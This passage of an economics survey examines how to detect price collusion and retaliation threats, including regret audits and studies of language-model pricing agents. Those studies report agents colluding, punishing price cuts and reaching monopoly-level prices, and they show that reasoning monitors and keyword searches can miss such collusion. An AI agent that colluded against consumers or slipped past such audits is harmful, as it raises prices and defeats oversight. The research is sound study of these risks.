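Such a test identifies a margin but cannot show whether a threat is behind it. It could not distinguish Tran and Yu's deterred agents from their enforcers, because both charged the same price.

### Gasoline stations

Researchers often study gasoline prices because the product is nearly uniform and stations display their prices. In Toronto, Noel (2007) collected prices from 22 stations twice a day for 131 days and found a repeating cycle in which prices jumped and then slid back down over about a week. The frequency of collection matters a great deal, because weekly data would have missed most of this cycle. The slide is a regular part of the cycle, as it was for the Q-learners in Klein's experiments, and can start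 without a defection, so an analyst could mistake it for a price war.

The strongest evidence about how a gasoline cartel worked comes from Quebec, where investigators tapped the participants' telephones. In 2008 Canadian authorities charged 13 people and 11 companies with fixing prices in four local markets: Victoriaville, Thetford Mines, Magog and Sherbrooke. *Collusion with Asymmetric Retailers* (Clark and Houde, 2013) uses court documents that summarised and quoted the calls.

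The retailers differed in costs and in the number of stations they owned, so equal treatment would have given the stronger ones good reason to undercut. The cartel compensated them by letting them raise their prices later than the others, which allowed them to attract the others' customers with the old, lower price in the meantime. Clark and Houde estimate that these delays could be worth a substantial amount and could make deviations considerably less frequent.

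In the deterrence condition, the delays raise the loss from punishment for the firms most inclined to cheat, because a firm that leaves the cartel loses its favoured position as well as the high price. The calls are direct evidence that the retailers fixed prices and arranged these delays. The effect on deviations comes from a model of the repeated game rather than from observed punishments, so it indicates only that the arrangement could have kept the cartel stable.

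In Perth, Australia, petrol retailers coordinated their price cycles without any known agreement. Before 2001, according to Ellison's summary of Wang (2009), BP would raise its prices around midday on a Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday, Caltex would follow within two or three hours, and Shell within three or four. From January 2001 the law required every retailer to submit the next day's price by 2 p.m., so a leader could no longer see within hours whether others would follow. The cycles broke down but returned within four months, and average margins hardly changed apart from the first few weeks.

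Margins did rise later. Byrne and de Roos (2019), in *Learning to Coordinate*, used 15 years of prices from every station in the city. They describe how, over about three years, BP led price rises and experimented with their timing until the whole market adopted a simple pattern of price jumps on Thursdays followed by cuts of about two cents a litre each day.

The increase in margins and the regular timing are good evidence of coordination but much weaker evidence of retaliation. A firm might follow BP on Thursday because it fears a price war, or because it expects the others to follow and sees that it too will earn more if they do. To separate these explanations, an analyst could look for Thursdays when a large retailer did not join the increase and compare price changes over the following days with the usual decline of two cents. If rivals cut prices faster than that, and by more than their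 ordinary best response, they were probably reacting to the retailer's refusal.

### Pricing software

The best-known field study of pricing algorithms also concerns gasoline. Software that sets prices automatically became widely available to German stations in 2017, but nobody published a list of the stations that used it. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) inferred adoption from sudden shifts in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted at about the same time.

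Stations that adopt software may differ from those that don't, and may have adopted it because they expected their margins to change. The researchers therefore predicted whether a station would adopt the software from adoption by the other stations in its brand. A decision at a brand's headquarters is less likely to reflect conditions at one station.

Margins rose at stations with competitors nearby but not at stations with a local monopoly. In markets with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software. When both did, margins rose by 28%, according to the 2020 working-paper version of the study. The lack of an effect at monopoly stations counts against the simplest innocent explanation, that the software was just better at predicting what customers would pay.

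Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing software, which Assad and colleagues interpret as a sign that the algorithms had learned to collude. That is plausible, but the software cannot have learned in the way the Q-learners in the standard pricing game did. Those agents needed at least 400,000 periods, and a station that changed its price 20 times a day would make only about 7,300 changes in a year. The algorithms would have had to learn much faster or start from earlier training. Station managers may also have taken a year to trust the software and adjust its settings.

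These margins do not show what would have happened to a station that undercut its rivals. Quick responses to rivals do not show it either, partly because the researchers had used response speed to identify adopters. A station that instantly matches every price cut may be deterring its neighbour, or it may equally be following its own best response faster than before. Separating the two would require price cuts unrelated to local demand and a best-response baseline for each market.

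Brown and MacKay (2022), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, came closer to isolating a response. They collected hourly prices for seven allergy drugs from five online retailers over about 18 months. Two retailers could change prices at any hour, while the others followed fixed schedules. One of the slower retailers changed prices only on Sundays, just after midnight. Brown and MacKay compared weeks with and without a price change by this retailer, assuming that its changes were unrelated to anything else that affected its rivals. The two fast retailers responded, but only after a day and a half or more.

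The fast retailers also charged less, and Brown and MacKay offer an explanation that involves no punishment. A slow retailer knows that a fast one will undercut it whatever price it chooses, so it gains little by cutting. It keeps its price fairly high, the fast retailer sets a price slightly below it, and both prices end up higher than if the two had chosen simultaneously. A retailer's expectation that its rival will respond to a price change can therefore keep prices high, even if each response is the most profitable one at the time.

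In rental housing, rivals may also use the same pricing software. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2024) applied a conduct test to American apartment buildings whose managers used such programs. A model in which users coordinated their rents fitted the data better than one in which each maximised its own profit, and it implied that coordination raised rents by about $25 per apartment a month. A shared program that recommends rents to competing landlords could coordinate them without any landlord threatening another. A landlord might still refuse the recommendation and charge less. To tell whether anyone retaliated, researchers would need records of such refusals and of what the program then recommended to nearby buildings.

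## Profitable deviations that nobody takes

In the deterrence condition, g is what a firm would gain from a deviation before its rivals could respond. If g is positive and the firm still does not deviate, fear of retaliation is one possible reason. Several tests can detect such gains from ordinary records of bids and prices, so investigators don't have to wait for a price war or force a deviation. These tests can show that a firm is passing up profit, but they can't show the reason.

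### Missing bids in Japanese procurement

In a typical procurement auction, firms submit sealed bids for a contract, and the lowest bidder wins and receives the amount it bid. *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2022) found that very few losing bids for Japanese public works were just above the winning bid, so winners could often have asked for slightly more and still won.

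The researchers had data on about 7,100 auctions held by 14 municipalities between 2004 and 2018, and about 78,000 national construction auctions held between 2001 and 2006. The average contract had a maximum price of about $230,000 in the municipal auctions and $1 million in the national ones. For each bid, they calculated

margin = (own bid − lowest rival bid) / maximum price.

A bid wins if its margin is negative and loses if it is positive. In both datasets, unusually few margins were close to zero. This gap disappeared when the researchers removed the winning bid from every auction and compared the remaining bids in the same way, so rounding does not explain it.

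To see why the gap is suspicious, suppose a firm with cost c bids 100 and wins a share D of its auctions. If it bid 101 instead, it would win a smaller or equal share D′. Bidding 100 is the better choice only if

(100 − c) × D ≥ (101 − c) × D′.

Since costs can't be negative, this requires 100 × D ≥ 101 × D′. A firm that wins 20% of its auctions would therefore have to win 19.8% or less if it bid 1% more. If it would still win 20%, the higher bid is more profitable whatever the firm's costs.

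The test works even if the analyst doesn't know what each bidder knew and costs change from one auction to the next. It assumes that bidders' expectations about their chances are right on average and that winning one contract doesn't affect a firm's later costs. The analyst can select auctions only by facts the bidder knew when it bid, such as the location or its own bid. Selecting the auctions a firm won would bias the test, because the firm could not have known it would win them.

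Lower bids can also be profitable. In the city of Tsuchiura, Chassang and colleagues calculated that a 2% cut would have raised a bidder's average chance of winning from 22.6% to 66.2%. For a typical bid of 100, that cut is profitable unless the firm's cost is above about 97. High costs could therefore explain why firms did not lower their bids, but then it is harder to explain why they did not raise them slightly. At a cost of 97.56, raising a bid of 100 by only 0.08 increases the profit on a contract by 3.3%, and in Tsuchiura such a small increase barely changed the chance of winning.

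Together, these conditions give an estimate of the largest share of bids that could have been competitive. In Tsuchiura, this limit was 87% when only small bid increases were considered. It fell to 40% after adding 2% cuts and tied bids, and assuming that firms bid at least 2.5% above cost. Among the 30 most active firms in each dataset, the limit was below 100% for 18 municipal bidders and 24 national ones.

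The profitable cuts are more relevant to deterrence than the gap itself. A losing firm that could nearly triple its chances of winning with a 2% cut may hold back because it fears a price war. A cartel has little reason to punish its chosen winner for bidding slightly higher if it still wins. Chassang and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise because cartels avoid tied or nearly tied bids, which authorities already treat as suspicious, in which case it would be evidence of coordination but not of a threat.

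Other evidence does link the gap to collusion. Japan's competition authority investigated four groups of firms in the national data: suppliers of bridges, floodgates, electric traffic signs and pre-stressed concrete. After the investigations began, the gap disappeared in every group except the concrete firms, which initially denied the charges and seem to have continued colluding for a while. The gap was also much smaller when bids were below 80% of the maximum price than when they were above 90%.

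A firm can fail the test without colluding, for example because it misjudges its rivals. Random errors are a less convincing explanation, since they would tend to fill the gap.

Earlier screens looked for prices that varied unusually little, suspected cartel members that bid differently from other firms, or bids that were too closely correlated. A companion test, from *Using Close Bids to Detect Cartels in Procurement Auctions* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues, 2019), uses the close bids that do occur to examine firms that appeared to take turns winning. Firms can take turns without colluding if their costs rise when they are already busy. But when two competing bids are nearly equal, which one wins is largely luck, so narrow winners and narrow losers should be similar. If the narrow winners are consistently the firms whose turn it was, cost differences are a poor explanation.

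Firms can also learn to pass a screen. Kawai and Nakabayashi followed a group of firms after an intervention and found that their bids no longer failed a test for bid-rigging. Other evidence suggested that the firms were still colluding and had started to conceal it.

### External and calibrated regret

Regret applies the same idea to a seller's prices. Let uₜ(p) be what the seller would have earned in period t at price p, given its rivals' actual prices in that period, and let pₜ be the price it charged. External regret compares its actual profit over T periods with the profit from the best single price:

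external regret = max over p of (1/T) × Σₜ [uₜ(p) − uₜ(pₜ)].

Calibrated regret, also called swap regret, allows a different replacement for each price the seller used. A rule σ might replace every 1.92 with 1.65 and leave every 1.47 unchanged. The calculation uses the most profitable such rule:

calibrated regret = max over σ of (1/T) × Σₜ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)].

In the standard pricing game, a firm that always charges 1.92 against a rival that does the same has a regret of about 0.07 per period on both measures. The measures differ once prices vary. Suppose both firms switch together between 1.92 and the Nash price of 1.47. Each earns 0.280 on average but could have earned 0.308 by always charging about 1.59, so its external regret is 0.028. Replacing only the high price with 1.65 would have earned it even more, so its calibrated regret is 0.037.

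Prices can be too high even when external regret is zero or negative. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) gives an example with two sellers and buyers who value each seller's product at a random amount between 0 and 1. Seller 1 has a cost of 0.1 and can tell when a buyer values both products at 0.5 or less. It charges these buyers 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, which is what seller 2 charges everyone.

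Seller 1 earns about 0.178 per buyer, slightly more than it could earn with any single price, so it has no external regret. But charging 0.60 whenever it now charges 0.66 would raise its profit to about 0.191 per buyer, so its calibrated regret is at least 0.013. This shows that it is not competing for the buyers who are willing to pay more. Hartline and colleagues therefore base their audit on calibrated regret.

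### Auditing a seller from its own records

To calculate regret, an auditor needs to know what the seller would have sold at prices it did not charge. Hartline and colleagues get this information from random variation in the seller's own prices. For every period, the auditor needs the price charged, the amount sold, and the probability with which the algorithm chose each possible price. The auditor does not need the source code or the rivals' prices. The audit has four steps:

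1. Estimate sales at each price. If the seller charged a price with probability π and sold x, record x/π for that price and 0 for every other price. A price charged in 1% of periods then counts a hundredfold when it occurs, which makes the estimate right on average.
2. For every price the seller used, find the replacement that would have increased estimated profit the most, and add up these gains to get calibrated regret.
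3. Repeat the calculation for every plausible cost and keep the lowest regret, since the auditor may not know the seller's true cost.
4. Add a margin for sampling error. The seller passes if the total is at most twice a chosen target, r.

With k possible prices, a highest price of P and a smallest probability of π for any price, the audit is reliable with probability 1 − α once the number of periods reaches

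T = 2 × ln(2k²/α) × (kP/r)² × (1/π + 1)².

A test is reliable here if it passes a seller whose regret is at most r and fails one whose regret is at least 2r at every plausible cost. To reliably fail a seller that forgoes 0.07 per period in the standard pricing game, r must be 0.035 or less. With 15 prices, a highest price of 1.97, at least a 1% chance of each price and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 130 billion periods, which is more than 4,000 years for a seller that sets a new price every second.

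The formula gives an amount of data that is always sufficient, though much less may be enough in practice. Still, the audit is unsuited to a shop that changes its prices once a day. Hartline and colleagues recommend it for online markets with very frequent transactions.

The original audit also required every price to have some chance of being chosen. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removed this requirement. For a price that the seller never uses, the new audit assumes the highest sales consistent with the data. Since demand does not rise with price, a price of 1.65 cannot sell more than 1.55 would have sold in the same period. If the seller never used a lower price, the audit assumes that every customer would have bought. The result is pessimistic regret, the highest regret that the data allow.

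These assumptions put the burden of proof on the seller. A firm that always charged the same price would fail the audit, whether that was the Nash price or the monopoly price, because its records would not rule out that it could have charged more without losing any customers. The audit can clear a seller only if the seller has experimented with different prices, so failing it is not by itself evidence of a high price.

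Uncertainty about costs creates the opposite error. Hartline and colleagues simulated two Q-learners with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 for a million periods. They usually settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the most profitable competitive outcome of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. If the maximum allowed regret were 0.006, the seller would fail if the auditor knew its true cost and pass if the auditor considered 0.3 plausible.

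In the standard pricing game, a firm with a cost of about 1.53 instead of 1 would maximize its profit by matching a rival's price of 1.92. An auditor who cannot rule out that cost cannot tell whether 1.92 is a monopoly price or a competitive one. Records of what the firm pays its suppliers would help more than a longer log of its prices.

### One seller with low regret

If every seller's calibrated regret approaches zero at its true cost, play approaches an equilibrium of the single-round game. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) explains that this excludes threats because a single-round game has no later round in which to carry them out. The conclusion depends on all the sellers having low regret.

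Arunachaleswaran and colleagues showed how high prices can be when only one seller is certain to have low regret. In their simplest market, production costs nothing, the highest possible price is 1, and the seller with the lower price serves everyone. Competition would push the price close to zero, but in their numerical results each seller earns about 37% of the monopoly revenue and buyers pay an average of about 0.74.

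A simplified version of the strategy explains these numbers. One seller ignores its rival and draws its price at random in every period, with probability 0.37/x that the price exceeds x, for every x between 0.37 and 1. The other seller uses a learning algorithm with low calibrated regret. If the learner charges x, it earns x × 0.37/x = 0.37 on average, so every price in this range is equally profitable. A tiny change to the odds makes a price just below 1 the learner's best choice.

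The learner then charges almost 1 and makes a sale in the 37% of periods when its rival draws an even higher price. The random seller makes a sale in the other 63%, at an average price of about 0.58, so it also earns 0.37 per period. Neither seller threatens the other, and the learner has almost no regret.

The random seller does have regret. With the learner's prices held fixed, it could have earned nearly 1 instead of 0.37 by charging slightly less than the learner in every period. Hartline and colleagues therefore reply that an audit of both sellers would catch it. But the random seller is not making a mistake, because if it always charged almost 1, the learner would soon find undercutting profitable. The random seller passes up an immediate gain because its rival would respond, but that response would be ordinary competition rather than punishment.

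An audit based on external regret can miss both sellers. Hartline and colleagues constructed a market in which one seller manipulates another that uses a common type of learning algorithm. Both charge high prices a substantial share of the time and earn more than in any competitive equilibrium, yet each seller's external regret approaches zero.

Bidders may also be able to hide coordination in ordinary noise. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) considers bids that vary in ways an auditor cannot explain. This variation gives even honest bidders some regret. If conspirators coordinate only the unexplained part of their bids, each one's bids look normal when considered alone and its regret is no higher than an honest bidder's, so an audit lenient enough to pass honest bidders will also pass the conspirators.

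### Regret without fear

High regret has explanations other than fear of retaliation. In the standard pricing game, a firm that charges twice its cost against a copy of itself, as Tran and Yu's deterred agents and enforcers did, forgoes about 0.10 in profit per period. It forgoes the same amount whether it expects retaliation, follows a fixed habit or, like Asker and colleagues' agents, has stopped trying better prices.

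Hartline and colleagues accept that a seller using a poor algorithm can fail their audit without colluding. They consider this a minor problem for a rule about which algorithms firms may use, since better ones are readily available. That is a reasonable defence of the rule, but a failed audit still should not count as proof of a punishment strategy.

An agent that would punish if provoked can also have low regret. The audit evaluates one run, not the algorithm that produced it. Hartline and colleagues give the example of a seller that tosses a coin to choose between a collusive and a competitive algorithm, and passes the audit if the competitive one comes up. Similarly, a seller that has never had reason to retaliate can pass even if its program contains a rule for retaliating.

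Studies of language-model agents sometimes use "regret" for a different quantity. *Colosseum* (2026) examines groups of agents that are meant to maximise a shared objective, and looks for a smaller coalition that steers the group towards a different goal. Its regret measures are based on the shared objective, not on the profit an individual agent passes up. A high value could be evidence that a coalition has harmed the group, but not that any member was afraid to leave the coalition.

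### Adding evidence of a response

Regret measures the immediate gain from a price cut, because it is calculated with the rival's actions held fixed. A forced deviation lets the rival react, so it can measure the later loss. These are the two sides of the deterrence condition. The table shows how to interpret a firm's regret alongside its rival's response to a forced price cut.

| Firm's regret | Rival's response to the cut | Most likely interpretation |
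|---|---|---|
| High | Stronger than a best response, and the cut loses money | The rival's punishment makes undercutting unprofitable |
| High | About as strong as a best response | The firm may be anticipating ordinary competition |
| High | None, and the cut makes money | Habit, failure to learn, or fear learned from another rival |
| Low at the true cost | Any | There is little immediate gain for a threat to deter |

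Even the first row does not show that the firm holds back because of the threat. It might have kept its price high out of habit, while its rival happened to be willing to punish a price cut. Retraining the firm against a rival that cannot respond would help distinguish these explanations, with the usual caveats about retrained agents.

In real markets, a rule change can sometimes replace the forced deviation. *Collusion in Auctions with Constrained Bids* (Chassang and Ortner, 2019) studies what happens when a government sets a minimum price for procurement bids. The minimum limits how low bids can go in a price war, which makes the punishment milder.

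Suppose two firms can each do a job for 80, and the government will pay at most 100. They both bid 100 and have an equal chance of winning, so each earns 10 on average. A firm that bids slightly less wins for certain and earns about 10 more in that auction. If both firms then bid at cost forever, it loses 10 in every later auction. With a discount factor of 0.6, those losses are worth 15 today, which is more than the gain, so the threat of bidding at cost deters undercutting.

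Now the government sets a minimum price of 88. Each firm would still earn 4 on average during a price war, so the loss per auction falls to 6 and its present value to 9. The threat no longer deters undercutting. A lower collusive price would not fix this, because it would reduce the loss along with the gain. The winning bid drops from 100 to 88. If the firms had been competing, the minimum price would have raised it from 80 to 88.

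A minimum price that lowers winning bids is therefore evidence that a threat had been keeping them high. Chassang and Ortner found this pattern in Japanese data and concluded that minimum prices had weakened collusion. Their evidence points to collusion in Tsuchiura before October 2009. The missing-bids test, applied to the same auctions, shows that firms were passing up profitable bids and that at most 40% of bids could have been competitive. The effect of the minimum price suggests that firms passed up those bids partly because they feared a price war.

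## Reading threats and fear of retaliation in transcripts

Missing bids and high regret can show that a firm passed up profit, but not why. A language-model agent may have written down an explanation in its reasoning, notes to itself or messages to other agents. The investigator then has to decide what kind of statement the explanation is and whether the agent acted on it.

Economists have read the records of human cartels in much the same way. Genesove and Mullin (2001), in *Rules, Communication, and Collusion*, studied detailed notes on the weekly meetings of the Sugar Institute, the American refiners' association. The Institute raised prices by standardising its members' business practices, which made price cuts easier to see. It did not fix prices or output. At the meetings, refiners interpreted and adapted their rules, explained actions that others might mistake for cheating, and worked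 out whether anyone had cheated. Some members cheated, but this provoked only limited retaliation.

A price log would miss most of this. If one refiner cut its price and nobody responded, the log would not show whether the others had accepted its excuse or had stopped caring about the agreement. The notes also show that a working cartel may retaliate very little, so a transcript with few threats does not rule one out. But the refiners used their meetings to decide what to do, and it is less certain that a language model acts on what it writes.

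### Four kinds of statement

A transcript can mention retaliation in at least four ways. The example lines in this table are invented and involve two firms that both usually charge 1.80.

| Code | Example line | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to another agent | "If you go below 1.80 again, I will charge 1.50 for five periods." | Whether the writer responds this way to a forced cut |
| Private plan to retaliate | "If the rival drops below 1.80, charge 1.50 for five periods, then go back." | Whether the writer responds this way to a forced cut |
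| Fear of retaliation | "Cutting to 1.65 would win customers now but could start a price war." | Whether the writer cuts its price when the rival cannot respond |
| Report of punishment | "Charged 1.50 this period because the rival cut to 1.65." | Whether the log contains both price cuts, in that order |

Threats, plans to punish and reports of punishment are evidence that the writer is willing to punish, while fear of retaliation is evidence only that the writer expects punishment from someone else. A deterred agent could express this fear in every period and still ignore a rival's price cut, and the rival it fears might ignore one too.

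Coders also need rules for lines that resemble these four but don't belong to any of them. "Customers punished my last price rise" is about the market. "The rival charges 1.63, so my best price is now 1.54" describes an ordinary best response. "Let's both stay at 1.80" proposes cooperation without a threat. "Start a price war to drive the rival out" is a plan for an attack, not a response to a deviation.

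When an agent threatens or plans a punishment, coders should record what would trigger it, how low the price would go and how long the punishment would last, since these details determine whether it could deter a price cut. Coders should work without seeing the prices, because knowing that a price war followed could lead them to read a threat into a vague sentence.

### What GPT-4 pricing agents wrote

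Fish and colleagues designed pricing agents that kept much of their memory as readable text. In every period, GPT-4 received its instructions, its cost, a price ceiling, up to 100 periods of market history, and the two files it had written in the previous period, one for plans and one for insights. It then wrote down its reasoning, replaced both files and chose a price.

The agents did use these files. In a separate test with a single firm, all 12 agents found the monopoly price when they kept both files, but only 6 did when the researchers erased both after every period. When the researchers erased only the plans, 11 agents found the price, and when they erased only the insights, all 12 did. The agents could therefore largely make do with either file alone.

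The two-firm experiment had 42 runs, half with the profit prompt and half with the undercutting prompt. Fish and colleagues split the agents' plans into 88,419 sentences and searched for "price war" or "pricing war". They found 239 matches, about 0.3% of the sentences. Runs with the profit prompt, which led to higher prices, produced 49% of the sentences but 60% of the matches.

An agent that mentions a price war may want to start one. To check, the researchers used an embedding model, which turns a sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. They averaged the lists for four sentences about avoiding a price war, did the same for four about starting one, and measured which average each match was closer to. Of the 239 matches, 221 were closer to the average for avoiding a price war.

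The method classified all 14 validation sentences correctly, but eight of them had also been used to build the two averages, so only six were a real test. The search also misses agents that plan to match every price cut but don't use the word "war", so it is much better at finding fear than at finding plans to retaliate.

A broader analysis sorted all the sentences into 20 clusters by meaning. The cluster most typical of the undercutting prompt was about continuing to undercut the competitor, and the one most typical of the profit prompt was about keeping prices within a profitable range. Another cluster was about reducing production costs, which the agents had no way to do, so some of what they wrote could not have guided their actions.

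How often agents mention price wars is also a poor guide to their prices. Fish and colleagues tried a third prompt, which added a preference for earlier profits over later ones to the undercutting prompt. The average price was 1.685, almost identical to the 1.689 under the original undercutting prompt, but the agents' plans were 1.8 times as likely to include concern about price wars. Such concern was at least as common as under the profit prompt, where prices were substantially higher. The researchers speculate that mentioning the future made the model think about it more, even though the prompt played down the future's importance.

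### Implanting a fear

To test whether written fears affect prices, Fish and colleagues developed a method they call implantation:

1. Take three sentences about avoiding price wars from plans written under the profit prompt.
2. Reset a finished run to the moment before one of periods 2 to 13.
3. Replace one agent's plans with one of the three sentences and erase its insights.
4. Let the agent choose a price, and compare it with the price it chose in that period of the original run.

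They repeated this for both agents in all 42 runs, which gave 3,024 new prices. They then did the same with four sentences about undercutting the competitor. The table gives the average change in price, in the units of the standard pricing game.

| Implanted text | Both prompts | Profit prompt | Undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a price war | +0.039 | +0.020 | +0.058 |
| Undercut the competitor | −0.038 | −0.050 | −0.025 |

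An increase of 0.039 is about 9% of the distance between the Nash price and the monopoly price. The effect is modest, but it comes from a single sentence in a single period.

The researchers erased the insights in both experiments, and prices moved in opposite directions. Erasing the insights might have changed prices by itself, but the gap of 0.077 between the two averages must come from the implanted text. Without a neutral sentence for comparison, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the warnings about price wars and how much from the advice to undercut.

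Fish and colleagues suggest that the warnings had less effect on agents given the profit prompt because those agents were already inclined to avoid price wars. That fits the results, but so would any other reason for those agents to favour high prices.

A more serious problem is that the implanted sentences contained advice about prices as well as a reason for it. One began, "Try to avoid drastic drops in our price to prevent a price war". An agent that followed the advice and ignored the reason would also charge more. A cleaner test would keep the advice and change the reason, for example to protecting the product's reputation. If prices rose just as much, fear of retaliation would not explain the increase.

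In the implantation experiment, the researchers changed what an agent wrote about its rival, but they did not force a price cut to see how either agent would respond. The results are therefore good evidence that these agents acted on their written plans, and weaker evidence that fear of a price war kept their prices up. They provide no evidence that either agent would have started a price war.

### Writing about price wars and waging them

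Tran and Yu compared what pricing agents wrote with how the agents reacted to forced price cuts. They counted the responses that contained "price war" or any form of "retaliate", and their search included any visible reasoning.

| Agent | Responses with either term | Reaction to a rival's forced cut |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46% | Punished it |
| GPT-5.2, only current profit counts | 2% | About a best response |
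| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 15–16% | No more than a best response |
| Mistral-7B | 9% | Almost none |
| gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | 5% each | No more than a best response |
| Qwen3-8B, told to punish | 0% | Punished it |

GPT-5.2 wrote about retaliation most often, and it did retaliate. The open-weight models that wrote about retaliation without being told to punish did not retaliate. They may have been expressing fear, which would be consistent with their behaviour, since an agent can fear a price war without being willing to wage one. Their words would mislead an investigator only if they were counted as evidence of enforcement.

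By contrast, the agent in the last row reliably punished forced price cuts but never used either term. Its instructions described the punishment as a pricing rule, and it had no retaliation to report because both firms held the monopoly price throughout ordinary play. A keyword search of its transcripts would have missed that it was enforcing a cartel.

Rates from different studies are hard to compare. The GPT-4 agents wrote 25,200 sets of plans, so the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war appeared in at most 1% of them. Tran and Yu's rate for GPT-5.2 is nearly fifty times as high, but the gap is not a reliable measure of how much the models' fear of a price war differs, because Tran and Yu searched whole responses, used a broader search term and tested a model that writes in a different style.

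Reading the plans is more informative than counting words. Tran and Yu read every agent's final plans and looked for a rule to match the rival's price cuts, at least within some range of prices. They found one in 9 of 16 plans by GPT-5.2, 6 of 40 by gpt-oss-20b and 2 of 32 by gpt-oss-120b. One GPT-5.2 plan had the instruction "match the cut immediately next round (do not undercut)". The other models' rules mostly covered prices near the Nash level, where matching a cut is close to a best response, and those models did not match cuts when tested.

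Even for GPT-5.2, the plans did not predict which markets ended up with high prices. Both firms had a matching rule in one of the two sessions that reached cartel-like prices, but only one firm did in the other. Both firms also had a rule in a session that settled at low prices.

Tran and Yu ran the most direct test of whether a written plan guides behaviour. They rebuilt a cartel-like session and changed only the objective, so that only current profit counted. GPT-5.2's plans still contained the rule to match price cuts, but the model no longer followed it.

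This complements the implantation experiment, in which Fish and colleagues changed the plans and kept the objective. Tran and Yu did the reverse, and both changes affected how the agents priced. A plan to retaliate that an agent follows under one prompt may therefore have no effect under another.

### Messages between traders

Unlike a private note, a message can deter a rival because the rival reads it. Tran and Yu let pairs of traders in the Kyle market, a model of trading on private information, send each other one short message per period. A language model then labelled a random sample of 300 messages from each run. Many messages only reported that the asset was worth nothing that period, when there is no reason to trade, so they excluded these when calculating percentages.

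Qwen3-8B proposed acting together in 79% to 84% of its remaining messages, while Mistral-7B did so in only 16% of its messages. Neither model threatened to punish a rival for trading more than agreed. The labelling model marked some of Mistral's messages as conditional, but most of these were contrarian bets such as "I'll buy if you sell again."

The proposals to act together were not collusive either. Informed traders in this market earn more if both place smaller orders, yet more than half of Qwen3-8B's messages proposed trading more, such as "Let's buy in coordination to maximize profit." These traders traded far more aggressively than the Nash level, with a collusion index of −6.5 when they could see each other's orders. When the researchers forced one of them to deviate, the other did not respond. A search for "coordinate" would have flagged traders whose competition reduced their own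 profits.

These are small models, so the lack of threats is weak evidence of what stronger ones would write. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models used communication to collude.

### Comparing stated causes with price data

An investigator can check whether an agent's reasoning accurately describes its behaviour, rather than look for threats. Lee and Park (2026) did this in *Faithful yet Collusive* for nine language models in a 300-round version of the pricing game. In each round, an agent saw both firms' last prices and its own total profit, reasoned step by step and chose a price.

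The researchers built two maps of causes for each run. For the first, another language model read the reasoning and listed every claim that one thing affected another, such as the rival's price affecting the agent's own. The researchers kept any claim that appeared in at least 5 of the 300 rounds.

The researchers built the second map from the recorded prices, sales and profits, partly using Granger tests. A Granger test checks whether adding the past values of one series improves predictions of another series based on its own past. If the rival's earlier prices help predict the agent's next price in this way, the map includes a link between them. The researchers added links from a second method that also tests for effects within the same round.

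They then scored how much the two maps' links overlapped and whether the shared links agreed in direction. If the reasoning and the data each contain four links, and three appear in both, there are five distinct links in total, so the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6.

A separate measure, the intent gap, compared the agent's stated intentions with its prices. The researchers classified the reasoning in each round as competitive, cooperative or neutral by its wording. They classified the price as competitive if it was clearly below the rival's last price, cooperative if it was clearly above, and neutral otherwise. The gap is 0 if each category is as common in the reasoning as in the prices, and it can be at most 1.

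The table gives results for six of the nine models in two-firm markets.

| Model | Profit index | Match between maps | Intent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.13 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

The profit index is probably too high. An index of 1 means the monopoly profit, the most a pair of firms can earn, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.04 under one of the two prompts. Lee and Park list Nash and monopoly profits of 0.183 and 0.316, whereas the standard demand formula gives 0.223 and 0.337. If their game used the standard formula, the corrected index would be about 0.79 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.30 for GPT-5. Both would still be well above the Nash level, but Claude Haiku 4.5 would be close to it.

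GPT-5 had the most accurate reasoning of the nine models and earned more than the Nash profit. The statement "my rival's price affects mine" is true whether an agent undercuts its rival, plays its best response or punishes price cuts, so an accurate list of causes is compatible with any of these strategies. Lee and Park found no significant relationship between accuracy and profits across the nine models, but a sample this small cannot rule out a moderate one.

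They reasonably conclude that monitoring an agent's reasoning is not enough by itself to protect against collusion. Their subtitle, that such monitoring cannot detect collusion, goes further than the evidence. They found that inaccurate reasoning was not a warning sign of high prices, but they did not test whether someone reading the reasoning could recognise collusion. They also write that a regulator could have identified coordination from the Claude models' reasoning.

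The comparison also cannot establish whether anyone was punishing price cuts, because a Granger test uses only prices from ordinary play, in which nobody forced a deviation. Like the regression on a rival's last price, the test can find a link between two agents that are only best-responding to each other, and find no link between two that would punish a price cut but are holding a steady price.

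This may explain one of the low scores. In markets with three firms, Lee and Park compared the rivals each agent mentioned with the rivals whose prices helped predict its own. In one run, the three Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents all mentioned both of their rivals, but only one of the six possible links appeared in the prices. Lee and Park count this as inaccurate reasoning. But in a typical run, these agents reached a stable price near the monopoly level within 20 rounds. They may have been watching their rivals closely, as they wrote, and would have responded if one had cut its price.

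The language model that listed causal claims could also record the risk of a price war as a cause. The researchers had to leave this risk out of the main comparison because no price or profit series measures it, so their accuracy score doesn't cover fear of retaliation. The intent gap has a similar limitation. It classifies two firms that hold the monopoly price together as neutral, because neither charges more or less than the other.

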